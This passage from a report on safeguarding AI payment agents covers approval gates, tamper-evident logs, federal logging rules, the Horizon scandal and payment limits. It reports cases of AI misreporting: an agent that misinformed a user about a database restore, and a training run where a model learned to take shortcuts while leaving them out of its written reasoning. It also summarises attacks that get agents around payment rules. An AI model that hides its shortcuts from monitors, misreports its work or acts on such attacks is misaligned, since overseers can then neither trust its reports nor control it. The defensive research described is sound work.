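The signature is genuine, the approval has two hours left, and nobody has used the one-time number, but the digests differ, so the executor refuses to pay. It should also cancel the approval and alert an employee, who can phone the company on the number in the signed contract. If the letter was false, the employee restores the old account and the official approves the payment again.

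The executor could instead pay the account in the approved request without checking the supplier file. That would also prevent the letter from redirecting the payment, but if the company really had changed banks, the money would go to its old account. Refusing to pay is better because nobody knows at 14:00 which account is right.

The example depends on the request containing the account number. If the request identified the supplier only by its number, 3071, its digest would be the same at 14:00 as at 10:00, and the executor would pay the thief.

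*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested this gap between approval and execution on 10,302 proposed actions. In 4,403 of them, a simulated change after approval, such as a revoked authority or a different target, made the action invalid. Checking only at approval let all 4,403 through. Tying the approval to the action alone let 60.5 percent of them through. Tying it to both the action and the circumstances that justified it blocked every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

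The same mechanism let through 25 percent of 2,560 attacks in a broader test suite by other researchers, because those attacks changed facts that the approval did not cover. An agency therefore has to list every fact that should cancel an approval if it changes. For the roof repair, these would include the account, the contract's status and the official's authority to approve. Covering too much can block legitimate actions, as an earlier version of Shu's system did whenever another program replaced an authorisation record with an equivalent one.

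The official can't read a digest, so they have to trust that the screen shows what they are signing. An ordinary program, not the agent, should therefore generate the screen from the fields of the request. The European Commission's regulation similarly requires banks to protect the information they display to the payer.

Schedules need more care than single payments. For a batch, the EU rule ties the code to the total and the payees, but not to each payee's amount. A respondent to a consultation by the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, objected that someone with a small payment in the batch could take most of the money without changing the total, and wanted the approval to link each amount to its payee. Payment schedules should do this, because software can compute a digest of 5,000 lines almost as easily as of one. The digest proves that the agency pays the schedule the officer certified,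 but not that the officer read it.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

If the connection drops just after the executor sends a payment, the agent may receive no confirmation and submit the request again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran agents from three model families through 10,152 simulations of high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents proposed the same action again in 39.8 percent of the simulations, and in 58 percent of those where the confirmation was lost.

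One-time numbers alone do not prevent duplicate payments. The executor will reject number 58210 the second time, but the approval service may issue a new number for the same approval, and the payment then goes out twice. Xu and colleagues found this weakness in the existing single-use methods they tested.

One way to prevent duplicate payments is to keep a permanent record of each approval and the exact payment it covers. If the agent requests approval for the same payment again, the approval service finds that record and does not issue a new approval. The executor also attaches the same reference to every retry, so the bank can recognise a repeat and return the original result. In 12,000 tests that stopped and restarted the software at different points, this method produced no duplicate payments.

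This protection works only if the bank's payment service recognises repeated references. When the simulated service did not, duplicates occurred despite the permanent record. Treasury OIG found a similar weakness in a real system, ITS.gov, which accepted repeated schedule numbers. An agency should check how its payment service handles repeated references before connecting an agent to it. The request should also include the invoice number, or the software might treat payment for a second $40,000 repair as a retry of the first.

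### How well separate gates worked in tests

Of the 313 cases in Jing's benchmark, 54 are normal tasks and the rest are dangerous operations, attempts to get around the rules, misuse of approvals, and faults. Jing compared eight variants, from no control to the full system.

In the main attack test, 98.3 percent of 117 attempts to get around the rules succeeded when there was no control. A simple gate reduced this to 43.6 percent, and the full design without a sandbox to 30.8 percent. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits what the agent's software can access regardless of what the gate allows, reduced it to 7.7 percent.

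The sandbox therefore made a large difference. The same action can be written as many different commands, so a gate that examines commands will miss some of them. A payment form with ten fields is simpler, so a payment gate should be easier to write. But the office still needs its own version of the sandbox, such as network rules that let the agent's computer reach the gate and nothing else in the payment system.

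The 7.7 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 relevant cases in the real sandbox, five attacks (7.6 percent) succeeded. The close match is partly luck, since these were not the five attacks the model had predicted.

The system also refused six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1 percent). The gate had allowed all six, but they required access to places that the sandbox blocked. A payment office would have the same problem if its gate allowed payments up to $50,000 but its payment system blocked any over $25,000. Someone has to keep the two sets of limits consistent.

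Jing, the sole author, tested computer commands on one machine, not payments, and did not test agents that collude. The prompt-only models let through 94.7 percent of the attempts to get around the rules. The difference is large, but this is not a matched comparison because the prompt-only models judged a smaller sample of cases.

Running the system also exposed four defects that design review had missed. One made part of the system refuse every request, which looked like strict enforcement, and another caused the log to lose records when several programs wrote to it at once.

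Gong and colleagues simulated financial actions in company treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. In each field, they tried nine kinds of attack, such as an excessive amount, a different recipient or a reused approval. All 36 attacks succeeded when the agent could act directly, 20 succeeded under what the paper calls a prompt policy, and none succeeded with a separate gate and executor. All three arrangements accepted the eight legitimate requests.

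None of the 36 attacks succeeded because each broke a condition that the gate or executor was programmed to check, and software without bugs had to refuse it. The test shows that the checks worked as intended, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would get past the system.

Despite its name, the prompt policy was ordinary code that checked a request beforehand but not again at execution. In all four fields, it stopped four kinds of attack and missed the other five, which gives 20 misses out of 36. A different selection of attacks would have produced a different number, so this result is not an estimate of how often prompts fail.

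Gong and colleagues used no live model in these tests. They wrote the bad requests themselves to see whether the system would carry them out, whoever made them. That was reasonable, since the gate's decision does not depend on the model. But the tests did not measure how often real agents would make bad requests or how much legitimate work they would fail to finish.

Sankar and colleagues fill part of that gap by testing five live models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, as agents in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without a gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 conversations, compared with none when the gate was in place.

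The gate had little effect on task completion when its refusals included a reason. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the gate and 70.9 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When refusals included no reason, agents completed 68.9 percent. A payment gate's refusals should therefore identify the rule a request broke, for example that the supplier's new account still needs confirmation. They should not reveal its fraud-detection thresholds, because an outsider may be directing the agent.

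In a separate set of attacks, the gate reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's own message from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and of instructions hidden in material the agent read from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the agents in this test had read-only permissions, so the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. At the telephone company, where legitimate tasks needed no changes to data, the completion rate stayed at about 75 percent. A gate with read-only permissions thus suits an agent that answers questions about invoices, but these results provide less evidence about an agent that prepares payments.

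### What a gate cannot judge

The gate can confirm that a request agrees with the records, but not that the applicant is who they say they are. For example, a thief might claim unemployment benefit with a stolen identity. The claimant number is real, the amount follows the formula, the bank account matches the application, and an official has signed. The request passes every rule because the thief supplied the facts that the gate checks.

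Gong and colleagues distinguish between conditions that software can enforce, facts for which it can only record someone's assurance, and judgements left to people. Software can enforce a $10,000 limit. It can also require an inspector's signature for the roof, but this proves only that the inspector signed, not that the roof is sound. People must judge whether $10,000 is a sensible limit and whether the official understood the request.

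A gate that checks one action at a time can also miss a harmful combination. An agent with permission to update supplier records and request payments could change a supplier's account and request a payment to it a minute later, and both actions might follow the rules. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the approver what sequence of actions the pending one would complete. The approver would then see that an agent had changed the account just before the payment request, which the payment form alone would not show.

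Rules can also cover sequences of actions. *Sapien* (2026) is a policy engine that allows an action only if the agent's full history, including that action, fits a permitted sequence. A payment office could require a phone call to the supplier between any change of account and the next payment. The gate would need a history covering every agent, or one agent could change the account and another could request the payment without the call.

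An agent can also do harm through what it writes, without taking a harmful action. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks of this kind succeeded 30.2 percent of the time with the gate and 41.0 percent without it. A payment agent might describe a false claim so convincingly that the official signs the approval, and the executor would then find nothing wrong with it.

### Who may change the rules

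Anyone who can edit the gate's rules can allow a payment that the rules were meant to stop. The finance office should set the rules. As with changes to an agent's prompt, one employee must write each rule change and another must release it, and neither should approve payments. Jing's system keeps the gate, its rules and the log where the agent cannot write to them, and stores a digest of the rules so that any tampering can be detected.

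Gong and colleagues suggest requiring more approvers and a waiting period for any large increase in a limit. An agency could let one official lower a limit immediately, because setting it too low delays payments but does not lose money. They also warn that whoever controls the key for upgrading the system may have more power in practice than any official with delegated authority. A single administrator with that key could bypass the list of approved officials by replacing the software that reads it.

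The agent's tool descriptions need the same protection as the rules. Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled tools that change data as read-only, and 97 percent of their 9,584 security tests then ended in an unsafe action. An employee who wrongly describes "update supplier" as a search function could therefore disable most of the gate without changing any rules.

Changing a rule also affects payments that officials have approved but the agency has not yet sent. In Gong and colleagues' design, each approval names a policy version, and the system refuses requests made under an old version. This prevents an agent from using a higher limit that has since been lowered, but a minor rule correction at noon could also block 5,000 approved payments. An agency can avoid most of these refusals by releasing changes after the day's payment run.

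Translating a written policy into rules can introduce errors that the gate will apply consistently. Sankar and colleagues used an AI tool to draft 45 rules, which people then reviewed and corrected. The team proved mathematically that its software applies the rules as written, but no proof can show that the rules match the policy's meaning. Somebody who knows payment law should read every rule, and the agency should test the gate on past payments for which the correct decision is known.

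An agency must also decide in advance what happens when the gate fails. Blocking every payment is safe for supplier invoices, but on the day pensions are due it would leave people without money for rent. Gong and colleagues recommend a manual procedure with its own approvers and records, which the agency later reconciles with the gate's records. Without a manual procedure, staff under pressure will probably find a workaround, which may still be usable after the gate is restored.

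## Access logs that show who did what

When a policy gate fails and staff have to pay pensions by hand, someone later has to match those payments with the gate's records. That works only if both sets of records are complete and unaltered. Audit logs are also needed when the gate is running, because if it lets a false payment through, the log may be the only way to find out how.

### What an entry should contain

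In the earlier roofing company example, an agent acted on a fraudulent letter at noon and replaced the company's account number, and at 14:00 the executor refused to pay. An employee now has to find out who changed the account number and why. She might not be able to tell from a record that meets only NIST's AU-3 control, but the entry below, with invented details, would give her a good start.

| Field | Entry |
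|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 88412, 12:00:07 |
| Agent | Supplier-file agent 14, model version 5.1, prompt version 23 |
| Acting for | Clerk 0652, supplier records |
| Action | Change bank account of supplier 3071 |
| Old value | Account ending 4417 |
| New value | Account ending 9902 |
| Source | Letter 7745, received 11:52 |
| Rule applied | Rule 12, version 8: a signed letter is enough. Result: allow |
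| Approval used | None required |
| Outcome | Change saved |

The old value lets her restore the right account without searching a backup. With the letter's number, she can read what the agent read and look for other changes that relied on similar letters. If prompt version 23 turns out to be faulty, the agency can use the version numbers to list everything the agent did under it.

The approval line shows that the agency's rule was too lenient. The words "none required" matter because an empty field could also mean that an approval went missing.

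Jing cites a similar list of fields from the compliance literature, with the sensitivity of the data added. The same literature recommends writing each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task. Jing's own system logs four events for each action: the gate's decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case. If the connection drops halfway through a payment, the log still contains the attempt. An execution with no gate decision before it suggests that somebody bypassed the gate.

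The log should also record reads and refusals. An agent that requests payroll records 40 times and is refused each time has changed nothing, but its owner should be told. In joint guidance reported by TechInformed, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and changes of privilege. They also advise using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs.

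### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The gate or the payment system should write the entries, not the agent, because an agent can be wrong about its own work. Replit's agent, for example, misinformed Jason Lemkin about restoring his database. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on the logs that an agent's harness, the software that runs it, keeps about itself. A tamper check on the harness's log flagged none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them. Because the errors were planted, the result does not show how often such errors would occur in practice.

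The log also needs append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until their retention period ends. Different people should administer the log storage and the payment system. Otherwise, one administrator could change a payment in the database and then delete the log entry that recorded the change.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes a digest that the software computes from the entry's contents and the digest of the entry before it:

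*dᵢ* = *h*(*dᵢ*₋₁, *i*, *cᵢ*)

Here *i* is the entry's number, *cᵢ* is its contents, and *h* is the digest function. *aiAuthZ* (2026) is a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine. It builds its log this way using SHA-256, a standard function that produces 64-character digests.

A toy version is easier to follow by hand. It adds one number from each entry to seven times the previous digest and keeps the last three digits of the sum as the new digest. The first entry has no previous digest, so it uses zero.

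| Entry | Event | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, an official approves payment to account 4417 | 7 × 0 + 4417 = 4,417 | 417 |
| 2 | 12:00, the agent changes the account to 9902 | 7 × 417 + 9902 = 12,821 | 821 |
| 3 | 14:00, the executor refuses to pay invoice 2231 | 7 × 821 + 2231 = 7,978 | 978 |

Suppose someone hides the change of account by replacing 9902 with 4417 in the second entry. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 336, which does not match the stored 821. If the culprit also replaces 821 with 336, the third entry no longer fits, because its digest should now be 583. (This toy function is easy to cheat, since adding 1,000 to a number leaves the digest the same. Nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent with SHA-256.)

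A culprit with full control of the log can recalculate every digest after the change. The chain then ends in 583 and passes every internal check. To catch this, the agency must regularly send the latest digest to somebody the culprit does not control, which engineers call anchoring. Anyone outside who holds the earlier digest, 978, will see that the log has changed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, can also mix a secret key into the digests, so that a culprit who can edit the log but does not have the key cannot recalculate them.

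Deletions from the end of the log are harder to notice. *BioFirewall* explains that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself valid, so if someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. The outside party therefore needs the number of entries as well as the latest digest. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which protects robots controlled by language models, adds that the time between anchors determines how much recent history can disappear without immediate detection. It suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high. A payment office could do that for each change of bank account and anchor everything else every few minutes.

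A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent's change had never reached the log, the refusal would have come directly after the approval, with a digest of 150. That two-entry chain would be valid, and anchoring it would only confirm that nobody had altered it since. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that anchors its digests on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. At the Treasury, the "over the shoulder" viewing of payment data would have left no entries in the log, and the chain would still have been valid.

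Finding such gaps requires a record from another source. In this example, the supplier file contains account 9902, and no log entry explains how it got there. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concludes that one authentic entry, together with a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do, can prove that the agent broke a rule, but proving that it never did requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared. An agency therefore cannot rule out unauthorised changes just because its own log shows none.

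### Entries lost when several agents write at once

Entries can also disappear without anyone deleting them. Jing's log lost 9.66 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, 21.93 percent with four programs, and 31.32 percent with eight. Another 12 lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning. If eight agents each wrote 1,000 entries under these conditions, about 2,500 of the 8,000 would be lost.

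In Jing's main benchmark, where actions came one after another, the full system recorded every step. An agency that tests one agent at a time would probably get the same result and discover the problem only after it had many agents running.

*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, notes that simultaneous writes can also make a hash chain inconsistent, because two writers may pick up the same previous digest. An investigator could mistake this accident for tampering. *enclawed* prevents it by queuing entries.

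Jing used a similar fix, in which a lock let only one program write at a time and the software forced each entry onto the disk before continuing. In five repetitions of each test, losses fell to zero with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing did not test more than eight writers, so the same lock may not suit 50 agents.

The loss rates come from a plain text file on one Windows computer. Databases have handled simultaneous writers reliably for decades, and a central payment system would normally use one. The risk is greater in a small office that sets up a few agents quickly and lets them all write to a shared file.

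Before making a payment or changing a bank account, the executor should wait for the log to confirm that it has stored the entry, even if the log is slow and even if payments stop whenever the log is down. Each agent's entries should also have their own sequence numbers, so that a jump from 416 to 418 shows that an entry is missing. An ordinary program can check for these gaps every few minutes.

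Lost entries might also cause wrong payments. Jing's software checks the log to see whether somebody has already used an approval. If the entry recording that use is lost, the software could accept the approval again. Jing does not report that this happened, but a payment office can prevent it by keeping its one-time numbers in a database.

Searching the log also takes time. Jing's software took 676 milliseconds to find the oldest record among 50,000 lines, and 228 after an improvement. An office that logs four events for each of 5,000 payments a day would write 50,000 lines in two and a half days, so a log that has to last for years needs a proper index.

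### Federal logging rules

US agencies now follow OMB memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (May 2026). It covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. It replaced a 2021 memo that required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a paper by Splunk, which sells log software. OMB concluded that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

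Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must show which identity performed an operation, which data was accessed, modified or destroyed, and whose privileges changed. They also need accurate timestamps from a common time source. Timestamps matter in the roofing case because the key question is whether the approval came before or after the change of account.

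The deadlines depend on a technical guide that CISA published on August 20, 2026, according to Barmettler (2026) in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture is here and the clock just started*. Agencies therefore had until November 18 to submit a logging plan, and they then have to move up a scale of maturity levels.

| Level | Deadline | Retention | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 18, 2026 | Retrievable for 6 months | Stored |
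| 2 | February 16, 2027 | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypted in storage |
| 3 | July 6, 2027 | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Encrypted in storage and in transit, regularly hashed |
| 4 | None | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Encrypted, with access only when needed and two approvals to retire a log |

The memo's list of minimum requirements includes six months of searchable logs, but the scale reaches six months only at level 4, which has no deadline. Given this slight inconsistency, the safer reading is that six months is required.

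An agency can also reach level 3 without logging its payment agents. That level requires logs from 90 percent of the hardware and software in a system's inventory, so the agents could be in the other 10 percent or missing from the inventory. The memo discusses AI as a tool for attackers and for people who analyse logs. It does not require agencies to log an agent's model version, its prompt or the approval it used, so the sample entry above goes well beyond what OMB requires.

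Keeping logs for one year is enough for many investigations of intruders but too short for disputes about money. OMB notes that its minimum retention period does not override other requirements, such as the records schedules that set how long agencies keep each type of record. A log entry that explains a payment ought to last as long as the payment record.

### The Post Office Horizon case

People in Britain needed such records for almost two decades. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran, in its branches in about September 1999. Horizon was ordinary software, and human support staff made the remote changes to its data, so the case applies to agents only by analogy.

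Sub-postmasters run branches under contract. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, they entered their counts of cash and stock into Horizon, which compared them with its own figures. They had to make good any shortage under £150 and could ask for time to pay a larger one. Horizon had no function for recording a dispute, and a branch could not trade in the next period until the sub-postmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures.

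Several hundred sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court's decision on the Horizon software, found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. An inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had entered it. The two sides had disputed this before the trial, but Fujitsu's witnesses accepted it by the time they testified.

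The experts on both sides agreed that holders of the most powerful role, APPSUP, could do more or less anything. Everyone in a large support team had the role for many years, although according to Fujitsu's internal documents they should not have. There were no logs of what privileged users did before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. The experts considered even the later logs a poor source of evidence about remote access. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had reported the weaknesses in 2011, and Fraser found that nobody corrected them promptly.

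The logs showed that staff used the APPSUP role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but not what they did each time. Fujitsu also kept forms documenting remote changes, but staff filled in a fair number of them afterwards, and the person who requested a change was often the one who monitored it. The records contained a single use of a special tool that inserted transactions into branch accounts, and the sub-postmaster had consented to it. Fraser called that tool a sideshow, because the powerful roles allowed staff to do far more without it.

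Fujitsu seems to have protected its logs well but recorded too little in them. In *Email Jonathan Gribben to Matthew Lenton* (Gribben, 2019), a thread that the later public inquiry published, Fujitsu explained that software copied security events to a separate system that privileged users could not access. That is good practice, but a protected record of when someone logged on does not show a sub-postmaster what happened to her accounts.

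Sub-postmasters could check very little because their transaction logs were available for only 42 days at first and later for 60. In September 2010, one of them reported losing £80 and blamed a system error. Support staff found no user error and asked for details of the transactions, but did not receive them. The relevant entries dated from July, and the live database kept entries for 40 days. A note on the case mentioned requesting the archived data, but Fraser saw no evidence that anyone had. Fujitsu closed the case as "no fault in product", but Fraser decided that the incident was evidence of a bug.

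Bugs could produce false shortfalls without any remote access. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses. Horizon's successor, Horizon Online, had the same fault, and the Inquiry was satisfied that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. Fraser found that remote changes had also sometimes affected branch accounts, but the records were too poor to establish how often.

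Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 because of the Horizon software, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, reported that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had taken their own lives as a result. The BBC reported that Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was falsely prosecuted in 2006 over a £36,000 shortfall. The inquiry's final report was due in September 2026 at the earliest, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and police were still waiting for it before recommending any charges.

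A clerk whose login an AI agent uses could end up in a similar position. If the agent redirects a payment, the change will appear in the log under the clerk's name, and she will have to prove that she did not make it. Giving the agent a separate identity removes much of this danger. She would also need to get the relevant entries from someone other than the people who run the agent, and those entries would have to still exist. OMB's minimum retention period is one year, but thirteen years passed between Hamilton's prosecution and Fraser's judgment.

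### Whether an agent's reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agency could store that text with each log entry. In the roofing case, the text might state that the letter used the company's letterhead and gave the right supplier number. This would help an investigator, because no other field records why the agent trusted the letter.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

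*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also quotes Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty taught the model to leave them out.

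This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model, so 36.4 percent is not an estimate for payment agents. But an agency could create the same pressure itself. If auditors complain that an agent's reasoning often mentions skipping the inspection report, and the vendor retrains the agent until such remarks disappear, the agent may still skip the report. Even before the penalty had time to work, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned.

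*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning is a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch misbehaviour. Later work supports the concern about fragility. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

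An agent's written reasoning can give investigators leads, but it is not proof of what happened. If an agent writes that it compared the letter with the contract, the access log should show that it opened the contract. If there is no such entry, the investigator should trust the log over the agent's account. Investigators should follow up when an agent writes that the inspection report was missing, but the absence of such remarks is very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

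### Storing sensitive records twice

A log that records old and new values, prompts and reasoning is more useful to investigators, but also to thieves. When an agent changes a supplier's bank details, the log stores them as well as the supplier file, and security staff who have no access to the supplier file may well have access to the log. If the log also stored everything agents read, it could soon contain a copy of much of the database.

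When an AI agent reads a record, the agency can log the record's number and the fields the agent opened, without their contents. After a leak, this is enough to work out whose data the agent saw. The log does not preserve what the record contained at the time, so the payment system has to keep earlier versions.

For changes, however, the values are worth storing in encrypted form, because an investigator cannot reverse a false account number without the old one. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that encrypts the contents of entries by default and can disclose them one event at a time, so an auditor examining the roofing company need not see anyone else's account.

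Deleting an old entry breaks a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* computes the chain from digests of the sensitive contents. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted contents, keeps the entry and its digests, and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and anyone can see, for example, that an agent changed an account at noon, but not which account number it entered.

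The remaining digests can reveal the contents that were destroyed. A Social Security number has nine digits, so an ordinary computer can calculate the digests of all one billion possibilities within minutes and find the one that matches. Software can prevent this by mixing a long random value into each digest and destroying that value along with the contents.

The agency also has to decide when to erase log entries. After Horizon, it would be hard to defend a rule that automatically destroyed the entries a clerk needed to clear her name. The agency should keep the logged values for changes to bank accounts and payments as long as it keeps the payment records, and longer if anyone disputes them. Prompts and reasoning contain more stray personal information and are weaker evidence, so a shorter period makes sense unless an investigation has begun.

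At its highest maturity level, OMB encourages agencies to use machine learning or AI to better detect suspicious activity. An AI agent given that job will read any outsiders' text in the logs, including any instructions hidden in a fraudulent letter. The agent should therefore have no write access to the log and no way to send data out.

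## Checking, holding and recovering payments

An investigator with a complete log can work out how a false payment got through, but the log does not recover the money. Until the payee withdraws the money, an agency may still be able to check the payment against other records, delay it, or ask a bank to return it.

Agencies already need these controls. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that 15 agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025, mostly overpayments. Agencies have usually paid first and investigated later. *Crushing Fraud*, a report from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that this "pay and chase" model works badly because the recipient has sometimes spent the money or disappeared by the time investigators identify a wrong payment.

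### Duplicate and payee checks

Treasury OIG found six duplicate schedules in ITS.gov, the system for international payments. The duplicates led to nearly $300,000 in improper payments. The agency that had submitted the schedules recovered the money 38 days after the payments went out. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service blamed that agency for the error but agreed to block repeated schedule numbers.

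The auditors found these duplicates by filtering the full data for anomalies. Their main sample, 81 of 16,674 international schedules selected for detailed testing, did not reveal them. A random sample of that size has only about a 3 percent chance of including any of six particular schedules. An ordinary program can run this kind of anomaly filter on every schedule before payment.

A repeated schedule number is the easiest duplicate to catch. But an agent that loses track of its work might put the roofing company's invoice on a new schedule with a new number. To catch that, the program has to compare the supplier, invoice number and amount across all schedules. It also has to avoid flagging rent as a duplicate, since rent goes to the same payee in the same amount every month.

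Payee checks test whether the money is going to the right person. The U.S. Treasury's Account Verification Service checks who owns a bank account and whether it is open (*Payment Integrity Journal*, 2023). Renata Miskell told Congress in January 2026 that the department was extending this kind of screening, along with checks for deceased payees and valid taxpayer numbers, to the payments it disburses (*Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026). These checks run before an agency certifies a payment, so the certifying officer can see the result. An ownership check would probably stop a payment to the roofing company if a thief had substituted his own account, but not if he had opened an account in the company's name.

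### Invalid taxpayer numbers

A nine-digit taxpayer number is clearly invalid if it contains letters or repeats a single digit nine times. Treasury OIG could see the numbers in 18 of the domestic schedules it sampled, and four of the 18 included clearly invalid ones. The bureau then searched two months of payments at OIG's request and found more than 560,000 with such numbers, worth about $23 billion. Of those payments, 98 percent came from the IRS.

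The auditors classed the $23 billion in payments with invalid numbers as "unknown", the official term for payments that an agency lacks the documents to judge. The figure is not an estimate of losses, because a payment with an invalid number may still go to the right person in the right amount. Without a valid number, the Treasury cannot tell whether the payee owes a debt that it should deduct, although some types of payment are exempt from deductions. The auditors also recommended that agencies tell the bureau when they need to use an invalid number, which suggests that some of these numbers may be deliberate placeholders.

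The bureau agreed with the recommendation to reject these payments and said it was evaluating ways to verify the numbers. It will send agencies guidance once a solution is in place. Rejecting numbers with letters or repeated digits would be easy to program, but doing so immediately could hold up about 280,000 payments a month. The bureau should first find out why the IRS uses them.

A format check would also miss a plausible but invented number, which is the error an AI agent is more likely to make. Catching that error requires comparing the number with the payee's name in official records. Miskell asked Congress for wider access to tax and Social Security records for this purpose, with some queries returning only "yes" or "no".

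International payments have a larger gap. Treasury OIG reported that the bureau had never compared payments through ITS.gov with its database of debtors since the system began in 2004. A partial analysis found more than 13,000 payments, totalling over $18 million, to people with recorded debts, though not all of that money was eligible for deduction. Management replied that it cannot yet make the comparison because buying and valuing foreign currency is complex.

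### Reconciling two systems

Reconciliation finds payments that are missing from one record or whose details differ between records. For each payment, a program compares the certified schedule with the payment system's record, the bank's confirmation and the ledger entry. If the roofing company's $40,000 appears in the bank's records but on no certified schedule, someone may have bypassed certification.

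Treasury OIG found that the payment type differed between the Secure Payment System and the Payment Automation Manager in 8 of 77 sampled schedules. One system offers 27 types and the other 14, so a payment could be "miscellaneous" in the first and "vendor" in the second. Bureau officials considered the differences immaterial because this field does not affect who gets paid or how much.

They are probably right about the payments, but such differences make reconciliation harder. The sample came from 56,030 schedules over about two months. If the same share of all the schedules differed, a program that compared every field would report around 5,800 mismatches, and staff could easily overlook an important one. The bureau could write a table that translates one set of types into the other, and treat any difference in account or amount as urgent.

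### How limits bound the loss

Limits on speed and size cap what a faulty agent can lose before somebody stops it:

*maximum loss = payments per hour × cap per payment × hours until detection*

An agent that makes 200 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each can lose at most $6 million (200 × $5,000 × 6) if it runs for six hours before anyone notices a problem.

| Case | Payments per hour | Cap per payment | Hours until detection | Maximum loss |
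|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | $5,000 | 6 | $6 million |
| Slower agent | 100 | $5,000 | 6 | $3 million |
| Lower cap | 200 | $1,000 | 6 | $1.2 million |
| Faster detection | 200 | $5,000 | 1 | $1 million |
| Unnoticed from Friday evening to Monday morning | 200 | $5,000 | 64 | $64 million |

Each improvement has a drawback. The slower agent takes 50 hours instead of 25 to complete a run of 5,000 payments. With the lower cap, people have to handle every payment above $1,000. Faster detection requires someone to be on duty, so an office with nobody there at weekends should stop its agents on Friday.

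A holding period shortens the time in which a fault can lose money before somebody notices it. If the system releases money four hours after approval and somebody notices the fault after six, two hours' worth of payments, or $2 million, is lost. A six-hour hold would have prevented the loss, provided that somebody could cancel the waiting payments. The executor must run its checks after the hold, at the moment of release, and the approval must still be valid then.

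The formula describes the worst case, in which every payment is wrong and as large as the cap allows. A subtler fault may lose less per hour but last longer. If the agent duplicates 2 percent of its payments, at $1,000 each, it loses only $4,000 an hour, but the total reaches $960,000 if nobody notices for 30 eight-hour days. Reconciliation is a better defence than payment limits against this kind of fault. The payment limits, like the limits on reading records, should apply to all agents combined.

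The Payment Automation Manager can issue instant payments, which typically reach the payee within seconds. After that, the sender usually needs the recipient's cooperation to recover the money. Any holding period therefore has to come before release, which removes much of the reason for paying instantly. An agency could set a lower cap for instant payments, such as $500, which would reduce the maximum loss in the starting case to $600,000. Emergency relief is the hardest case because many recipients are new to the agency and cannot wait.

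### The Bangladesh Bank theft

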